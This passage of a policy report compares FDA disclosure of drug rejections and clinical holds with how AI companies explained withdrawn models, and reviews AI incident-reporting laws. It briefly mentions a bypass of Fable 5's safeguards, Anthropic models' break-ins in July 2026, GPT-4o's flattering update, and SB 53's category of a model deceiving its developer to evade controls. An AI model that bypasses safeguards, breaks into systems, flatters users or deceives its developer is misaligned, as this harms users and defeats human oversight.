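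Those trials began before a 2007 law required many sponsors to post trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The law has only partly solved the problem. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers because 29.6% of the trials that had to report results had not done so, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*.

### When sponsors choose the words

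In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 complete response letters, in which the agency explains why it refused to approve a drug for sale, with the sponsors' press releases. They did not study holds. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that the press releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons in the letters, or 14%. They mentioned 52 of the 341 reasons related to safety and efficacy, which is the basis for the statement in the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) that sponsors did not mention 85% of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns.

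The percentage makes sponsors look somewhat worse than they were. The letters gave about 11 reasons each, some of them minor, and nobody would expect a press release to repeat them all. But some of the omissions were serious. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 of the letters, and sponsors did not disclose 13 of those requests. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one press release mentioned it.

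Sponsors disclose even less when the FDA refuses to review an application because it is too incomplete. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* that sponsors had announced 16 of 103 such refusals and disclosed 5% of the FDA's reasons.

Nobody appears to have published a similar study of hold letters, which outsiders cannot collect. Sponsors have much the same reasons to play down a hold as they do a refusal, so their announcements of holds are probably incomplete too.

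### The FDA publishes its refusals, on and off

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters. In September it added 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that sponsors had withdrawn, and promised to release future letters soon after sending them. It did not extend this policy to clinical hold letters.

The law firm Debevoise warned its clients in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that investors would now compare companies' statements with the FDA's own words. Some companies became more open. When the FDA rejected a drug from Disc Medicine in February 2026, the company published the rejection letter with its announcement, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*.

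Others objected. Capricor, which was developing a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, complained that the FDA had published its rejection letter without warning and had misinterpreted its data (Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters*, 2026). On 20 April 2026 a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company to end the policy, which the firm called unlawful. Failing that, the firm asked the FDA to warn a company before publishing a letter, give the company ten days to object, and explain in writing any decision to overrule the objection (BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*).

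The FDA stopped publishing new letters that month but did not confirm the pause until July. Days later it posted 14 more, Fierce Biotech reported. In early October the agency put the letters first in its plan for greater transparency. On 12 November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency seemed to have paused publication again.

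The policy is unstable partly because its legal basis is doubtful. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *FDA Makes Good on Promise to Publish CRLs for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) that FDA regulations forbid the agency to disclose a pending application that nobody has made public. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, called publishing certain letters "just not legal" (BioSpace, *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*). The agency has asked Congress for explicit permission. It also planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential (Eglovitch, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, 2026), but the proposed rule does not appear to have come out by early December. The FDA had until 17 October to answer the petition (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026), but no answer appears to be public.

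### How well did the AI companies explain themselves?

When a company withdraws an AI model, there is usually no regulator's letter to compare with its announcement. Readers can still check whether the announcement covers what users and other developers would want to know: what caused the fault, which tests missed it, how many people it affected, what harm the company found, and what the company changed.

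| Account | Cause | Tests that missed it | People affected | Harm found | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Tay, 2016 | An attack on an unnamed weakness | An "oversight", without details | Not given | Offensive tweets | Promised, without details |
| Meta on Galactica, 2022 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Demo paused |
| Google on Gemini, 2024 | Two causes | Not given | Not given | Inaccurate or offensive images | Feature paused, testing promised |
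| OpenAI's first post on GPT‑4o, 2025 | In outline | Not given | Only ChatGPT's total users | Possible distress | Rollback and a list of plans |
| OpenAI's second post, 2025 | In detail | In detail | Not given | Possible risks | Rollback and new release rules |
| US government on Fable 5, 2026 | A bypass, in an adviser's post | Not given | Not given | No evidence published | Three commitments by Anthropic |

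OpenAI's second post is the best of these accounts, and no law required the company to write it. In the first post, published three days earlier, OpenAI blamed its reliance on short-term feedback and described plans such as letting users choose among several default personalities, but did not mention its testers' doubts. In the second, OpenAI disclosed those doubts and admitted that it had not said enough about the update in its release notes. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.

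Somebody who read only the first post would have learned that OpenAI had misjudged its users' feedback, but not that it had also overridden a warning. The post was accurate but incomplete, like many of the press releases in the FDA's study. Readers learned about the testers only because OpenAI chose to publish a second post.

The largest gaps are in the two columns about people. Raghavan explained two separate faults in Gemini's pictures of people but did not say how many users had received the faulty pictures. A drug sponsor has to know how many people took its drug. A provider of a hosted model could often make a similar count from its server records, so the missing numbers are hard to excuse. Harm is much harder to measure, but none of the accounts describes an attempt to find out whether the product had hurt anyone.

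The US government gave fewer reasons than most of the companies, although it had forced Anthropic to act. The public learned about the order mainly from Anthropic, letters that reached the press, David Sacks's post on X and Jeffrey Kessler's testimony to Congress. Officials had good reason not to publish the exact wording that got past Fable 5's safeguards, but they could have said how serious they considered the bypass and what tests supported that view.

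### What must AI companies report?

Two laws now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a government, and a third takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the voluntary code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent cases, an authority such as the police |
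| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The EU's duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds precise reporting deadlines for companies that signed its safety chapter: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, but the EU has postponed the main rules for these systems until at least December 2027.

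SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, narrowly defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The second is a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and the third is a theft of model weights that does the same. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

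None of the three laws requires a company to tell the public why it withdrew a model. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only an annual summary without names. EU authorities must protect trade secrets in the information they receive. SB 53 does require large developers to publish their safety rules and to publicly justify any important change to those rules within 30 days.

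SB 53 would not have required a report on Tay's tweets, Galactica's false references, Gemini's pictures or the bypass of Fable 5, because no catastrophe, injury or deception of the developer had occurred. It probably would not have required one on the GPT‑4o update either, even if the update harmed some users' mental health. The EU's wider definition could cover a chatbot that seriously harmed someone's health, but the company would first have to discover the harm and link it to the model.

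Drug rules require a sponsor to warn every doctor who is testing the drug, as well as the FDA, so the people best placed to protect participants hear about a danger directly. These AI laws require the developer to report to a public authority, but not to warn its customers or other companies whose models may have the same fault.

### Trade secrets, security and shared failures

Drug companies have an interest in secrecy because a sponsor may spend years and a great deal of money discovering why a trial design fails, and a rival can learn this for free by reading the FDA's letter. The April 2026 petition claimed that one published letter had given competitors a roadmap to approval.

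But information that helps competitors can also keep their patients out of a badly designed trial. Gabriela Lenarczyk, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, calls failures "sources of knowledge" in Craven (2026), *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*. The case for sharing is stronger for a safety hold than for most refusals, because other people may be taking a similar drug at the time. After the deaths in Novartis's CAR‑T trials, Georg Schett criticised the company for sharing too little.

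The FDA could publish some information and withhold the rest. According to Craven, the European Medicines Agency asks a company to justify each passage it wants to conceal, and the agency makes the final decision. The agency also usually publishes an explanation when it refuses a drug or when a company withdraws an application, which shows that a regulator can give reasons without revealing a manufacturing process.

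Redaction takes staff time, however. According to Life Science Leader, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said this was why he had not published the complete response letters, rather than objections from industry. The FDA imposed almost 500 holds in 2022, more than all the complete response letters it had published by April 2026, so releasing every hold letter would be a large task. Publishing a short notice would take much less work. For trials already on the public register, the FDA could give the date of the hold, the legal ground and, where safety was the reason, the injury that caused concern. This would reveal little that a rival could copy, though the FDA might first have to change its confidentiality rules.

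Security is a better reason for secrecy in AI than trade secrets are, because attackers could use a full description of a bypass to repeat it. But it justifies delaying disclosure more than withholding it permanently. A developer can first tell the people who can fix the fault, then publish its cause once they have fixed it. Anthropic did something similar with its models' break-ins in July 2026, first notifying the organisations it could reach. Security is a poor reason for omitting the number of people affected or the harm found, because these details seldom help an attacker.
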